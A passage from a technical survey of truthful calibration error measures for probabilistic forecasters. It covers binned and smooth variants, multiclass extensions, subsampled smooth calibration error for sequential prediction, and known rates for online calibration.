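where $p_t$ is the true probability in round t. Every round belongs to exactly one bin. Adding up the two bins therefore gives a variance term that covers all T rounds, wherever the cut falls. Averaging over cut points gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{ATB}(r,y)\bigr] = \mathrm{ATB}(r,p)+\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(1-p_t).$$

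Here ATB(r, p) is the same formula with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes. It is never negative and is zero when the reports are truthful. The other term does not contain the reports, so the forecaster cannot lower it.

An evaluator can also use the variance term to find the score to expect from chance. If the reports in the ten-forecast record were all true probabilities, the expected ATB would be 0.0177. The observed 0.0039 is well below that, so the record shows no sign of miscalibration, although its ECE of 0.29 looks alarming.

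### Making binned ECE truthful

The same argument shows what is wrong with ordinary binned ECE and how little it takes to repair it. The squared version of binned ECE takes the average bias in each bin, squares it and weights it by the bin's share of the rounds:

$$\sum_{i}\frac{|B_i|}{T}\Bigl(\frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{t\in B_i}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T\,|B_i|}\Bigl(\sum_{t\in B_i}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2 .$$

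For truthful reports, a bin's expected contribution is 1/T times the average of p(1 − p) inside it. A bin with ten forecasts therefore adds about as much chance error as a bin with a thousand, so a forecaster can reduce its error by using fewer bins. If the weight is squared, a bin with a tenth of the rounds gets a weight of a hundredth, and the factor 1/(T|Bᵢ|) becomes 1/T². Each bin's chance error is then proportional to its number of rounds, and the total is the same however the reports divide the rounds.

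In the earlier example, 10,000 events have true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. With ten equal bins and the ordinary weights, truthful reports fall into four bins and have an expected squared error of about $9.6\times10^{-5}$. A forecaster that always reports 0.5 uses one bin and has an error of $2.5\times10^{-5}$. With the squared weights, the truthful forecaster's error falls to $2.4\times10^{-5}$, while the constant forecaster's is unchanged.

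Hartline and colleagues call measures with this weighting unnormalized binned squared errors. The bins can depend in any way on the reports and on chance, but not on the outcomes. ATB is the member of this family that uses two bins and a random cut. All members are truthful and complete, but some are not sound. For example, a measure with a single bin checks only whether the average report matches the overall frequency.

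Evaluators who prefer something closer to ordinary binned ECE can use quantile bins. They sort the reports, break ties at random and divide the list into k bins of equal size. Since every bin has T/k reports, the ordinary weights are all equal and the squared binned ECE is truthful as it stands:

$$\frac{k}{T^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Bigl(\sum_{t\in B_i}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2 .$$

Random tie-breaking splits a constant forecaster's identical reports across all k bins, so pooling no longer reduces the number of bins. Hartline and colleagues suggest letting k grow as the cube root of T, which gives about 22 bins for 10,000 forecasts. If k grows, the measure needs its leading factor of k. Without it, a forecaster whose reports were 0.1 too high in every bin would score about 0.01/k, which tends to zero, so the measure would not be sound.

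### A narrow margin

In the example with 10,000 events, truthful reporting beats the constant 0.5 by only about 4 percent under ATB, or $9\times10^{-7}$ in absolute terms. The absolute gap must shrink to zero as the number of events T grows, because both forecasters are calibrated and completeness requires their errors to tend to zero. For any calibrated forecaster whose cases are independent draws from the same population, the expected ATB is exactly the expected Brier score divided by T. The two forecasters' Brier scores are 0.241 and 0.250, and dividing these by 10,000 gives their ATB values.

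This margin is much smaller than the variation due to chance. When both forecasters predict the same 10,000 outcomes, the difference between their ATB scores has a standard deviation about eleven times its mean, so the truthful forecaster is roughly as likely to score worse as better on any one record. An evaluator would need about 500 such records for the average advantage to reach two standard errors. With the Brier score, one record is enough to distinguish the same pair, because the expected difference is nearly ten standard deviations.

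ATB does much better against a miscalibrated forecaster. Always forecasting 0.51 has an expected ATB of $1.25\times10^{-4}$, five times that of truthful reporting, whereas ECE ranks it far ahead of the truth. Of that expected ATB, $10^{-4}$ remains no matter how long the record gets.

A forecaster that minimizes its expected ATB has no reason to pool, however small the loss from pooling. But because the margin is narrow, a developer who picks the candidate model with the lowest ATB on one test set will often pick an uninformative one by chance. ATB is therefore not a practical way to detect whether a model is throwing information away.

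### Ties between the truth and the average

Truthful reporting can lose even its small advantage over a constant report. In the two-forecast example from the discussion of pooling, the true probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. Truthful reports have an ATB of 0.203 if the two outcomes are the same, 0.016 if only the likelier event happens, and 0.141 if only the less likely one does. Reporting 0.5 both times gives an ATB of 0.25 in the first case and 0 in the other two. Both strategies have an expected ATB of 0.094.

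This happens with every fixed list of probabilities. If a forecaster reports the average of the true probabilities in every round, all its reports fall in one bin and the excesses and shortfalls cancel exactly, so ATB(r, p) is zero, just as it is for truthful reports. The constant 0.5 scored worse in the larger example only because the average of 10,000 randomly drawn probabilities is rarely exactly 0.5. The expected squared distance between that average and 0.5 is $9\times10^{-7}$, which is the entire margin.

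Hartline and colleagues therefore distinguish two stages at which a forecaster might choose its reports. If it chooses after seeing the cases, truthful reporting is one of several best strategies. If it must commit to a rule for turning cases into probabilities before an evaluator draws the cases at random, truthful reporting is the only best strategy. Suppose the rule gives reports r, and let $\hat r$ be the true frequency of the event among cases that receive the report r. Their proof shows that the rule's expected error exceeds that of truthful reporting by at least

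$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat r-p)^2\bigr]+\frac{1}{T^2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r-\hat r)^2\bigr].$$

The first term penalizes lost information and the second penalizes miscalibration, so the sum is zero only if r = p.

Training a model fits the later description, since developers usually fix a model before they draw the test cases. But a doctor who writes down risks for twenty known patients chooses her forecasts after seeing the cases. She could report the group's average risk for every patient without raising her expected ATB, even though those reports wouldn't help her decide whom to treat first.

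Quantile bins remove some of the ties between truthful and untruthful forecasts. A constant forecaster's identical reports are split among several bins at random, so the excesses and shortfalls in each bin no longer cancel. With two bins and the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, truthful forecasts have an expected error of 0.19, while a constant forecast of 0.5 has 0.25. A forecaster can still replace the reports within a bin with their average without increasing the expected error. Adding a small multiple of the Brier score to ATB would break every tie, because truthful reporting is the only best strategy under the Brier score.

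### Continuity, smooth calibration error and running time

ATB changes by at most six times the average change in the reports, so small changes in the reports have little effect on it. Nudging the ten forecasts so that no two were equal raised their ECE from 0.29 to 0.39 but changed their ATB by well under 0.001.

The random cut also makes two bins enough. Suppose a forecaster says 0.6 half the time and 0.8 half the time, and the event happens on 70 percent of both kinds of occasion. A fixed cut at 0.5 puts all the reports in one bin, where the errors cancel. But a fifth of the possible cut points lie between 0.6 and 0.8, and any of these puts the 0.6 forecasts, which are too low, in one bin and the 0.8 forecasts, which are too high, in the other. The ATB settles at 0.001 as the record grows.

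If the evaluator adds the absolute biases and divides by T instead of squaring them, the result (ℓ₁-ATB) stays within a constant factor of smooth calibration error, though it is no longer truthful:

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,\mathrm{smCE}\;\le\;\ell_1\text{-ATB}\;\le\;6\,\mathrm{smCE}.$$

The lower bound comes from breaking up the slowly varying function in the definition of smooth calibration error into steps. Each step gives the weight −1 to reports below some cut point and 1 to those above it. Because the function's slope is limited, no narrow range of cut points can account for much of it. If the biases are small at nearly all cut points, then no slowly varying function can reveal a large error. For ATB itself, the corresponding bounds are

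$$\tfrac{2}{9}\,\mathrm{smCE}^2\;\le\;\mathrm{ATB}\;\le\;6\,\mathrm{smCE}.$$

Smooth calibration error is complete and sound, so ATB is too. Because of the squaring, ATB values are not directly comparable to ECE values. For example, a uniform bias of 0.01 gives an ATB of 0.0001.

These bounds give a test for calibration. A calibrated forecaster's ATB is at most 1/T with probability at least 3/4. A forecaster's ATB exceeds 2/T, also with probability at least 3/4, if the smooth calibration error of its underlying distribution is above some constant times 1/√T. Hartline and colleagues prove that no measure can reliably detect much smaller calibration errors from the same number of forecasts.

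A program can compute ATB exactly in O(T log T) time by sorting the reports and keeping running totals of the bias on each side of the cut. Rounding the reports first gives an approximation that is good enough for the test in O(T) time. The best known algorithms take O(T log² T) time for smooth calibration error and O(T² log T) time for the lower distance from calibration.

### Forecasts with more than two outcomes

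An image classifier assigns probabilities to many labels, and its calibration can be defined in several ways. Classwise calibration applies to each label separately. Among the images to which the classifier gives a 20 percent probability of "otter", a fifth should show otters, and the same should hold for every other label and probability. Confidence calibration compares only the highest probability with how often its label is right. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) constructs truthful measures for both.

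The binned error with squared weights extends directly to classwise calibration. For each label, an evaluator treats "the image has this label" as a yes-or-no event, computes this error from the probabilities given to that label, and averages over the labels. Each error is truthful, so the average is too. Lu and colleagues prove a more general result for vectors of probabilities, which covers full multiclass calibration. The derivation is the same as for ATB, with squared vector lengths in place of squares.

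Confidence calibration is harder because the forecaster's report determines which event the evaluator checks. Suppose there are ten labels and n images, and each image has one label with true probability 0.5, another with 0.4 and a third with 0.1. A truthful classifier names the likeliest label with confidence 0.5 and has an expected squared error of 0.25/n. If a classifier instead gives all ten labels a probability of 0.1, a tie-breaking rule picks the top label. If the rule picks the label whose true probability is 0.1, the stated confidence is correct and the expected error is 0.09/n. This error is lower because it is easier to predict whether an unlikely label will be correct.

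Lu and colleagues repair this by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by n:

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{B}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in B}(c_i-z_i)\Bigr)^2+\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i\Bigr),$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in the top label for image i, and $z_i$ is 1 if that label is right and 0 if not. The expected errors become 0.75/n for the truthful classifier and 0.99/n for the other. The added term is never more than 1/n, so it does not affect completeness or soundness.

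Their experiments address the practical complaint that changing the number of bins in binned ECE can reverse the ranking of models. They trained nine networks on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs with 100 labels, and saved versions throughout training. Before testing each version on 5,000 images, they corrected its overall confidence by temperature scaling, which uses a single number fitted to separate images. They ranked the versions by each calibration error, using 5, 20 or 2,000 bins, and computed the rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one reverses the other. The runs on a single network used 40 training sets of different sizes.

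| Measure | Truthful | 2,000 bins against 5, one network | 2,000 bins against 5, nine networks | Classification error against 5 bins, one network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence ECE | No | −0.285 | 0.624 | −0.277 |
| Squared confidence error, uncorrected | No | −0.115 | 0.608 | −0.121 |
| Squared confidence error, corrected | Yes | 0.272 | 0.760 | 0.272 |
| Squared classwise error | Yes | 0.895 | 0.907 | 0.884 |

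Reducing the number of bins from 2,000 to five partly reversed the ranking by confidence ECE within one network. With 2,000 bins, each bin holds 2.5 images on average, so confidence ECE is close to the plain distance between confidence and outcome. That distance depends mostly on accuracy, and its correlation with classification error is 0.972. With five bins, chance errors largely cancel, and the correlation between confidence ECE and classification error is negative. The ranking by classwise error was much the same with 2,000 bins as with five.

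The table is weaker evidence than it appears that truthfulness causes the stability. The comparison includes no non-truthful classwise error, so the stability in the last row could come from looking at all 100 labels instead of one. The correction helps less between confidence measures, which differ in truthfulness but have the same target. A correlation of 0.272 is still low, and between 20 and five bins the corrected error (0.642) was no more stable than confidence ECE (0.660).

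The theory in the same paper explains why a truthful error can still depend on the bins. Each of these errors, multiplied by n, is the sum of a proper loss and a penalty for any remaining miscalibration, and only the penalty depends on the bins. For 5,000 images and a bias of two percentage points in every bin, the penalty is 0.4 with five bins and 0.001 with 2,000. Lu and colleagues therefore claim stable rankings only when the miscalibration is small compared with the differences in loss. They warn that the guarantee may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, because these models' stated probabilities can be far from calibrated.

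When the models are nearly calibrated, the truthful error may add little, because its ranking is close to the ranking by Brier score or a similar proper loss for the top label, and a developer can compute those losses directly without choosing any bins. Lu and colleagues prove that if two classifiers are calibrated and one is more informative, meaning that adding noise to its predictions could reproduce the other's, then the more informative one never has the higher expected error under any truthful measure. ECE lacks this property. It protects an evaluator who has to publish a calibration error from favoring the less informative of two calibrated models.

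### Why the proof fails in sequence

The derivation for ATB relies on independent outcomes and on reports that do not depend on them. Dropping either condition can make misreporting pay.

Even in the batch setting, ATB can reward misreporting when outcomes are not independent. Suppose a forecaster makes two forecasts about the same toss of a fair coin, so the outcomes are always equal. Reporting 0.5 twice gives an ATB of 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. Reporting 0.21 and 0.79 lowers it to 0.202, because 58 percent of cut points separate the two forecasts, and at those points their errors are squared separately rather than added first. A test set with several questions about the same fact would create a similar incentive to misreport.

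In the sequential setting, misreporting can pay even when the outcomes are independent, since reports can respond to earlier outcomes. The total bias in a bin is the difference of two sums:

$$\sum_{t\in B}(r_t-y_t)=\sum_{t\in B}(r_t-p_t)-\sum_{t\in B}(y_t-p_t).$$

The first sum contains the forecaster's departures from the truth, and the second contains the chance errors. Squaring their difference produces a cross term, minus twice the product of the two sums. When the forecaster fixes its reports in advance, this product averages zero and the variance argument holds. A sequential forecaster that has seen more events than expected can raise its later reports above the truth. Its departures are then positively correlated with the earlier chance errors, so the cross term lowers the expected square. Its reports also determine which rounds share a bin, so the bins depend on the outcomes too.

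A single three-round block, with a fair coin followed by a certain 0 and a certain 1, shows the effect. The truthful forecaster is off by 1/2 on the coin and makes no other error, so its ATB is (1/2)²/3² = 1/36 for every cut point. The strategic forecaster reports 1/2 on the coin and on one of the certain outcomes. These two reports always share a bin, where their errors cancel, so its ATB is 0. Expanding the square gives 1/36 from the departure from the truth, 1/36 from chance, and −2/36 from the cross term.

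Over 100 such blocks, the truthful forecaster's expected ATB is about 0.0003, and the strategic forecaster's is still exactly zero. A truthful forecaster's errors are uncorrelated from one round to the next, even when the outcomes depend on one another, so its expected ATB in sequence is at most 1/(4T), and misreporting cannot gain more than that. Because ATB is a squared measure, this bound corresponds to an error of order 1/√T on the scale of smooth calibration error. Choosing different bins or weights cannot eliminate the gain, because Gokul and colleagues proved that every complete and sound measure leaves some gain from misreporting in sequence.

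## Scoring a random subset of rounds in sequential prediction

A later misreport can cancel an earlier error only if the evaluator counts both rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues used this observation to design the subsampled smooth calibration error (SSCE), which keeps each round with probability 1/2, computes smooth calibration error on the remaining rounds, and averages over all possible selections. They proved that truthful reports have an expected SSCE within a constant factor of the lowest achievable, even when outcomes depend on earlier outcomes.

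### Computing SSCE

Let K be a random set that contains each of the T rounds independently with probability 1/2. Then

$$\mathrm{SSCE}(r,y)=\mathbb{E}_{K}\left[\sup_{f}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\in K} f(r_t)\,(y_t-r_t)\right],$$

where f ranges over the same slowly varying functions as in smooth calibration error. The sum covers about half the rounds but the divisor is still T, so on a long record SSCE is about half the smooth calibration error. For example, a forecaster whose reports are all 0.1 too high has an SSCE of about 0.05.

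In the three-round block, both forecasters are off by 1/2 on the coin flip, and the correcting forecaster adds an opposite error of 1/2 on one of the rounds whose outcome is certain. Its two errors now cancel only if the evaluator keeps both rounds.

| Rounds kept, of these two | Probability | Truthful forecaster's total error | Correcting forecaster's total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
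| Only the coin | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the certain round | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Both forecasters have an average total error of 1/4, or 0.083 per round. The correction helps if the evaluator keeps both rounds and hurts if the evaluator keeps only the certain round, and the forecaster cannot tell which will happen.

The two forecasters still tie when the block repeats 100 times. For either forecaster, the kept errors in a block add up to 1/2, 0 or −1/2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, independently of the other blocks. The absolute value of the total over 100 blocks averages 2.82, which gives both forecasters an expected SSCE of about 0.0094. Under ECE and smooth calibration error, the truthful forecaster scored 0.013 and the correcting forecaster scored zero.

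The two forecasters' scores do differ on individual records. The correcting forecaster's SSCE is 0.0094 however the coins land, while the truthful forecaster's is 0.0066 if exactly 50 of the coins give 1 and about 0.011 if 56 do.

A record of T rounds has 2^T possible subsets, too many to score individually. An evaluator can instead draw m random subsets, compute the smooth calibration error on each, and average the results. Adding or removing one round changes a subset's total error by at most 1, so the subsets' errors per round have a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√T), and the standard error of the estimate is at most 1/(2√(mT)). For 10,000 rounds and 100 subsets, this bound is 0.0005. In the 300-round example, 100 subsets would estimate the correcting forecaster's score of 0.0094 with a standard error of 0.0007. The running time is m times that of computing one smooth calibration error.

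The evaluator should draw the subsets after the last report, or at least keep them secret until then. If a forecaster knew which subset the evaluator would use, it could correct its errors within that subset as easily as it can under ordinary smooth calibration error.

### What correcting past errors still achieves

Random selection makes corrections less effective, but it doesn't make them useless. Take the constant function f = 1, for which the total error is the sum of y − r over the kept rounds. Averaged over selections, this sum has

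$$\text{mean}=\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-r_t),\qquad \text{variance}=\tfrac14\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-r_t)^2 .$$

A forecaster can bring the mean to zero by misreporting in later rounds, but it cannot remove the variance, because squared errors do not cancel. Each misreport of an outcome that is certain adds to the variance. In the interleaved blocks, the correcting forecaster misreports 100 times, and the added variance offsets the entire benefit.

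In the version by Gokul and colleagues, with three long blocks, the forecaster needs only about eight corrections, which add little variance. Its expected SSCE is 0.0069, while truthful reporting still has 0.0094. As the blocks grow longer, the ratio of the truthful error to the forecaster's approaches √2, or about 1.41. Truthful reporting therefore cannot be guaranteed to come within any factor smaller than √2 of the optimal expected SSCE.

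### The proof for independent outcomes

The theorem of Haghtalab and colleagues states that a constant c exists for which

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{SSCE}(p^*,y)\bigr]\le c\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{SSCE}(S(y),y)\bigr]$$

for every strategy S, every number of rounds and every distribution of outcomes. In the terms used earlier, SSCE is multiplicatively truthful with factor c.

To prove it, they compare both sides with the accumulated variance of the outcomes,

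$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^*(1-p_t^*),$$

which measures how hard the outcomes are to predict. A fair coin adds 1/4 to V and a certain outcome adds nothing. When the outcomes are independent, V is a fixed number. The truthful forecaster's error is then at most of order √V/T and every strategy's error is at least of that order, apart from small terms that a more careful argument removes.

The bound for the truthful forecaster starts with the constant functions 1 and −1, for which the total error is the absolute difference between the number of events and its expected value. This averages at most √V. Smooth calibration error can be larger because it takes the worst case over infinitely many functions. Haghtalab and colleagues control this by chaining, approximating each function coarsely and then adding finer and finer corrections.

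At resolution δ, the corrections have a size of about δ, and there are roughly $e^{1/\delta}$ of them. The largest of N random sums typically exceeds the size of a single one by a factor of about √(log N), which here is √(1/δ). The corrections at this resolution therefore contribute on the order of

$$\delta\sqrt{V}\cdot\sqrt{1/\delta}=\sqrt{\delta V}.$$

Halving δ repeatedly gives the series √V × (1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + …), which adds up to about 3.4√V. Allowing slowly varying functions as well as constant ones therefore raises the bound by only a constant factor. Without the limit on slope, there would be too many functions for the series to converge. ECE has no such limit, and it can stay large for truthful reports. The accumulated variance of any subset K is at most V, so the same bound applies to every subset and therefore to the average over subsets.

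The lower bound has to cover every strategy, including those that use the true probabilities. A forecaster that reports 1/2 or less misses by at least 1/2 whenever the event happens, and one that reports more than 1/2 misses by at least 1/2 whenever it doesn't. Either way, the probability of a miss this large is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is at least p(1 − p). The expected number N of such misses over all rounds is therefore at least V.

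The evaluator then keeps or drops each of these rounds by a separate coin toss. Each miss adds at least 1/4 × (1/2)² = 1/16 to the variance of the total error, so N misses give it a standard deviation of at least √N/4. Other reports can shift the total but cannot cancel this variation, because the forecaster chose them without knowing the evaluator's coin tosses. Weighting the errors by the constant functions 1 and −1 gives the total and its negative, so SSCE is at least a constant times √N/T. When V is large, N is rarely much smaller than V, so every strategy has an SSCE at least of order √V/T.

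### Outcomes that depend on earlier outcomes

When the true probabilities in later rounds depend on earlier outcomes, V becomes random and can be correlated with the forecaster's errors. Haghtalab and colleagues isolate this difficulty in a problem about a random walk.

The walk tracks the winnings of a gambler who bets one dollar on each toss of a fair coin, for up to T tosses, and may stop whenever she likes. Let τ be the number of tosses she plays and X her total gain or loss. We want to show that the average of |X| is at most a constant times the average of √τ. In the forecasting problem, the outcomes are fair coin tosses until she stops and certain zeros afterwards, so a truthful forecaster's error comes only from the tosses.

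If she had to fix τ in advance, the size of her total would average at most √τ. We can't apply this bound to each possible value of τ separately and combine the results, because her decision to stop can depend on her winnings. Suppose she stops after 100 tosses if she is at least 20 dollars ahead or behind, and otherwise plays on to 10,000. In every game that ends after 100 tosses, the size of her total is then at least 20 dollars, twice √100. A higher threshold would make this ratio larger.

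The solution is to divide the tosses into epochs of 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time. Whether she reaches an epoch depends only on tosses before it. The tosses inside the epoch are therefore still fair, and her gain or loss during the k-th epoch averages at most √(2^k), even if she stops partway through. Adding the epochs gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert X\rvert\le\sum_{k}\Pr[\text{she reaches epoch }k]\cdot\sqrt{2^k}.$$

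If a game ends in epoch k, the terms up to that epoch form a geometric series that sums to at most about 3.4√(2^k). Such a game has lasted nearly 2^k tosses, so the whole sum is at most a constant times the average of √τ.

For the actual forecasting problem, Haghtalab and colleagues use epochs that double in accumulated variance instead of length. The variance within each epoch is bounded, so they can apply Freedman's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of unpredictable errors can drift when its variance has a known bound. Applying it to the whole record would have required a separate allowance for each possible size of V, and the constant would have grown with T.

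The lower bound meets a different obstacle. The expected number of large misses is still at least the expected V, but this does not imply the same for their square roots. Suppose the first event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and all later outcomes are certain zeros. A forecaster who always says 0 has one large miss with probability 0.0001 and none otherwise, so √N averages 0.0001. But √V is 0.01, a hundred times larger. The truthful forecaster's total error also averages about 0.0001, so the problem lies in using √V as the yardstick for such easy records. Haghtalab and colleagues replace it with

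$$\gamma(V)=\begin{cases}V & \text{if } V<1,\\ \sqrt V & \text{if } V\ge 1.\end{cases}$$

They then cut the record into blocks, ending each one when its accumulated variance reaches 1. If the probabilities in a block are fixed in advance, the block contains a large miss with probability at least 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. A similar bound holds when the probabilities depend on earlier outcomes. They group the blocks into epochs that double in size and find that the average of √N is at least 1/16 of the average of γ(V), whatever the forecaster does. The truthful forecaster and the best strategy therefore both have an SSCE of order 𝔼[γ(V)]/T.

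### The size of the constant and what it leaves open

The proof is not meant to give a useful value for c. Its upper bound on the truthful forecaster's error is (48 + 8 ln 2)(2 + 2√2), or about 259, times 𝔼[γ(V)]/T. For fair coin tosses, the true multiple is about 0.56. With fewer than about 17,000 tosses, the bound exceeds 1 and so gives no information.

Haghtalab and colleagues show that the constant C in the lower bound is positive, but they don't calculate it. Their argument would allow C = 1/2560, which makes c about 21 million. Khintchine's inequality, a textbook bound for sums with random signs, would raise C to 0.18 and lower c to about 47,000. Neither value of c is a realistic estimate of what a forecaster can gain. The example with three long blocks shows that the best possible c is at least 1.41, which is far below any value proved to be enough. Gokul and colleagues later brought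 the factor close to 1 by using a different measure.

The guarantee is relative, so its value depends on how an evaluator uses the scores. SSCE limits the ratio between a truthful forecaster's expected score and the lowest achievable one, which smooth calibration error leaves unbounded. The absolute gain from misreporting is still of the same order, though smaller in the examples. In the 300-round record with long blocks, misreporting gains 0.013 under smooth calibration error and 0.0025 under SSCE. If two models differ by a few thousandths on a record of that length, the one with the lower SSCE could still be misreporting to correct its past errors.

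SSCE never strays far from half the smooth calibration error. Haghtalab and colleagues prove the right-hand side of

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{smCE}(r,y)\;\le\;\mathrm{SSCE}(r,y)\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{smCE}(r,y)+O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt T}\right).$$

The left-hand side holds because any single function f detects, on average, half as much error in a random half of the rounds as in all of them. SSCE is therefore complete and sound, since smooth calibration error is. A cruder fix is to add 1/√T to everyone's smooth calibration error. Suppose 100 of 10,000 rounds are coin tosses and the others are certain. Truthful reports have an expected SSCE of 0.0003, but the cruder measure gives them more than 0.01, nearly all of it from the added constant. The noise in SSCE comes from the forecaster's errors, so it is small when outcomes are easy to predict and zero when every forecast is perfect.

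The theorem assumes that forecasts do not influence outcomes, and Haghtalab and colleagues give a counterexample in which they do. The first outcome is a fair coin toss. If the forecaster reports 0 in that round, every later outcome is 0. Otherwise, the tosses continue. Over 10,000 rounds, a truthful forecaster reports 1/2 each time and has an expected SSCE of about 0.0028. A forecaster who always reports 0 has an expected SSCE of 0.000025, because the only possible error is in the first round. They call this setup contrived and note that any natural calibration measure would fail in the same way. But forecasts commonly influence outcomes in milder ways, such as when a forecast that a machine will fail leads someone to repair it.

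### Calibration without knowledge of the probabilities

Truthfulness concerns forecasters that know the probabilities, or at least have beliefs about them. Researchers have separately studied how low an error a forecaster can guarantee when it knows nothing about them and an adversary chooses the outcomes. The adversary knows the forecaster's method and sees all past reports and outcomes, but must choose each outcome without seeing the current report.

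The forecaster has to randomize to keep its ECE low. If its reports were deterministic, the adversary could predict each one and choose the outcome farther from it, which is 1 for reports below 1/2 and 0 for the rest. The ECE would then be at least 1/2. Foster and Vohra's randomized forecaster has an expected ECE that shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$.

Hart gave a short proof of this rate in *Calibrated Forecasts: The Minimax Proof* (2022). If the adversary had to announce the probability of each outcome before the forecaster reported, the forecaster could round it to one of m evenly spaced values, which adds an error of at most 1/m per round. Each value would then cover about T/m rounds with a typical chance error of √(T/m), and adding up m such errors gives √(m/T) per round. Taking m = $T^{1/3}$ balances the two errors. For a million rounds, that means 100 values and an error on the order of 0.01.

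The real forecaster hears no announcement. But by the minimax theorem of game theory, if a player in a finite game between two opponents can guarantee a limit on its error against every announced random strategy, it can guarantee the same limit without the announcement by randomizing suitably. This proof shows that a good forecaster exists but does not give a practical way to compute its reports. An earlier proof by Foster (1999) does, with the same rate. In that proof, the errors at the m values are the coordinates of a vector, and the forecaster chooses reports that steer the vector towards zero, a technique known as Blackwell approachability.

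### Faster rates for ECE

The $T^{-1/3}$ rate stood for more than two decades. Dagan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* that the exponent could be slightly better, but did not give an explicit value. The $T^{2/3}$ in the title refers to the total error over all rounds. Dai and Fishelson (2026) gave the first explicit improvement in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, an expected ECE of order $T^{-0.33706}$. Over a million rounds, this is about 5 percent lower than $T^{-1/3}$ if the constants are equal.

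The method behind these results resembles correcting past errors. As in Hart's proof, the forecaster is first told the probability of the next outcome. Suppose events have happened more often than forecast when it said 0.7, and the next event has a probability of 0.4. Saying 0.7 again reduces the surplus by 0.3 in expectation. A forecaster that only rounds the probability it is told never does this, so the faster rate depends on the forecaster deliberately misreporting a probability it knows.

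Dagan and colleagues study a board game to find out how many errors such a forecaster can remove. The board is a row of n cells, each representing a range of probabilities.

1. One player, the pointer, selects an empty cell, which corresponds to the adversary's choice of the next probability.
2. The other player, the labeler, may erase any minus signs to the left of that cell and any plus signs to its right.
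3. The labeler then places a plus or a minus in the selected cell.

A plus stands for a surplus of events at that value and a minus for a shortage. The erasing rule reflects the example, where a surplus at 0.7 could be reduced because the new probability lay to its left. Signs that remain at the end represent errors the forecaster could not remove.

If all n cells could keep their signs, the game would not improve on the old rate. Dai and Fishelson describe a strategy for the labeler that leaves at most on the order of $n^{0.966}$ signs after n moves. They show that lowering this exponent from 1 to 1 − ε improves the exponent for ECE by ε/(9 + 6ε), which is 0.0037 for ε = 0.034.

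Their argument still relies on the minimax theorem, so it does not give an efficient algorithm. In *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, Zhang (2026) replaced the announced probabilities with estimates and added a layer of Blackwell approachability to control the estimation errors. This forecaster improves on $T^{-1/3}$ by an unspecified amount and runs in time $O(T^{7/2}\log T)$, which is on the order of 10¹⁵ operations for 10,000 rounds.

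Qiao and Valiant's proof that no forecaster can guarantee an ECE of order 1/√T shows that an adversary can force an expected ECE of at least order $T^{-0.472}$. The proof uses an earlier version of the board game in which erased cells stay closed. Dagan and colleagues raised this lower bound to $T^{-0.456}$ with an adversary that does not need to react to the forecasts. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, the best possible guarantee is between 0.0018 and 0.0095.

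### Rates for distance from calibration and SSCE

Measures that let nearby reports offset one another are easier to keep low, and a forecaster can do so without randomizing. Qiao and Zheng proved that a forecaster can guarantee a distance from calibration of order 1/√T. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues gave a simple, deterministic procedure that achieves this rate.

The procedure tracks an imaginary forecaster that sees each outcome just before reporting. This forecaster reports only the values 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1, and keeps a running total of outcome minus report for each value. The total at 0 can't be negative and the total at 1 can't be positive, so there must be two neighboring values where the lower one's total is at least zero and the higher one's is at most zero. The forecaster reports the higher value if the outcome is 1 and the lower value if it is 0. Either choice moves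 a total towards zero or past it by at most 1, so no total exceeds 1 in absolute value.

The real forecaster cannot see the outcome, but it can find the same pair of values and report either of them. It is then at most 1/m away from the imaginary forecaster in every round. The imaginary forecaster has m + 1 values with a total error of at most 1 at each, so the real forecaster's distance from calibration is at most

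$$\frac1m+\frac{m+1}{T},$$

which equals 2/√T + 1/T when m = √T. For 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.0201, whatever the adversary does.

Whether 1/√T was the best possible rate remained open until Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, proved it. Fair coin tosses are not enough to force such an error, because of the correction strategy described earlier. The adversary of Qiao and Zheng stops tossing coins once the error is large and repeats a single outcome, but this forces an error of only order $T^{-2/3}$. Ji and Gu make corrections more expensive. If S is the current surplus of events over forecasts, their adversary gives the next event the probability

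$$\frac12+\frac{3S}{4\sqrt T}.$$

With 10,000 rounds and a surplus of 20, the next event has a probability of 0.65, so the forecaster must report more than that, perhaps 0.68, to reduce the surplus. After a shortage of 20, it would have to report less than 0.35. Both reports are farther from 1/2 than the true probabilities, and both add to the error under the slowly varying function f(r) = 1/2 − r. The report of 0.68 adds 0.18 × 0.03 = 0.0054. An equal correction on a fair coin, reporting 0.53, would add only 0.0009.

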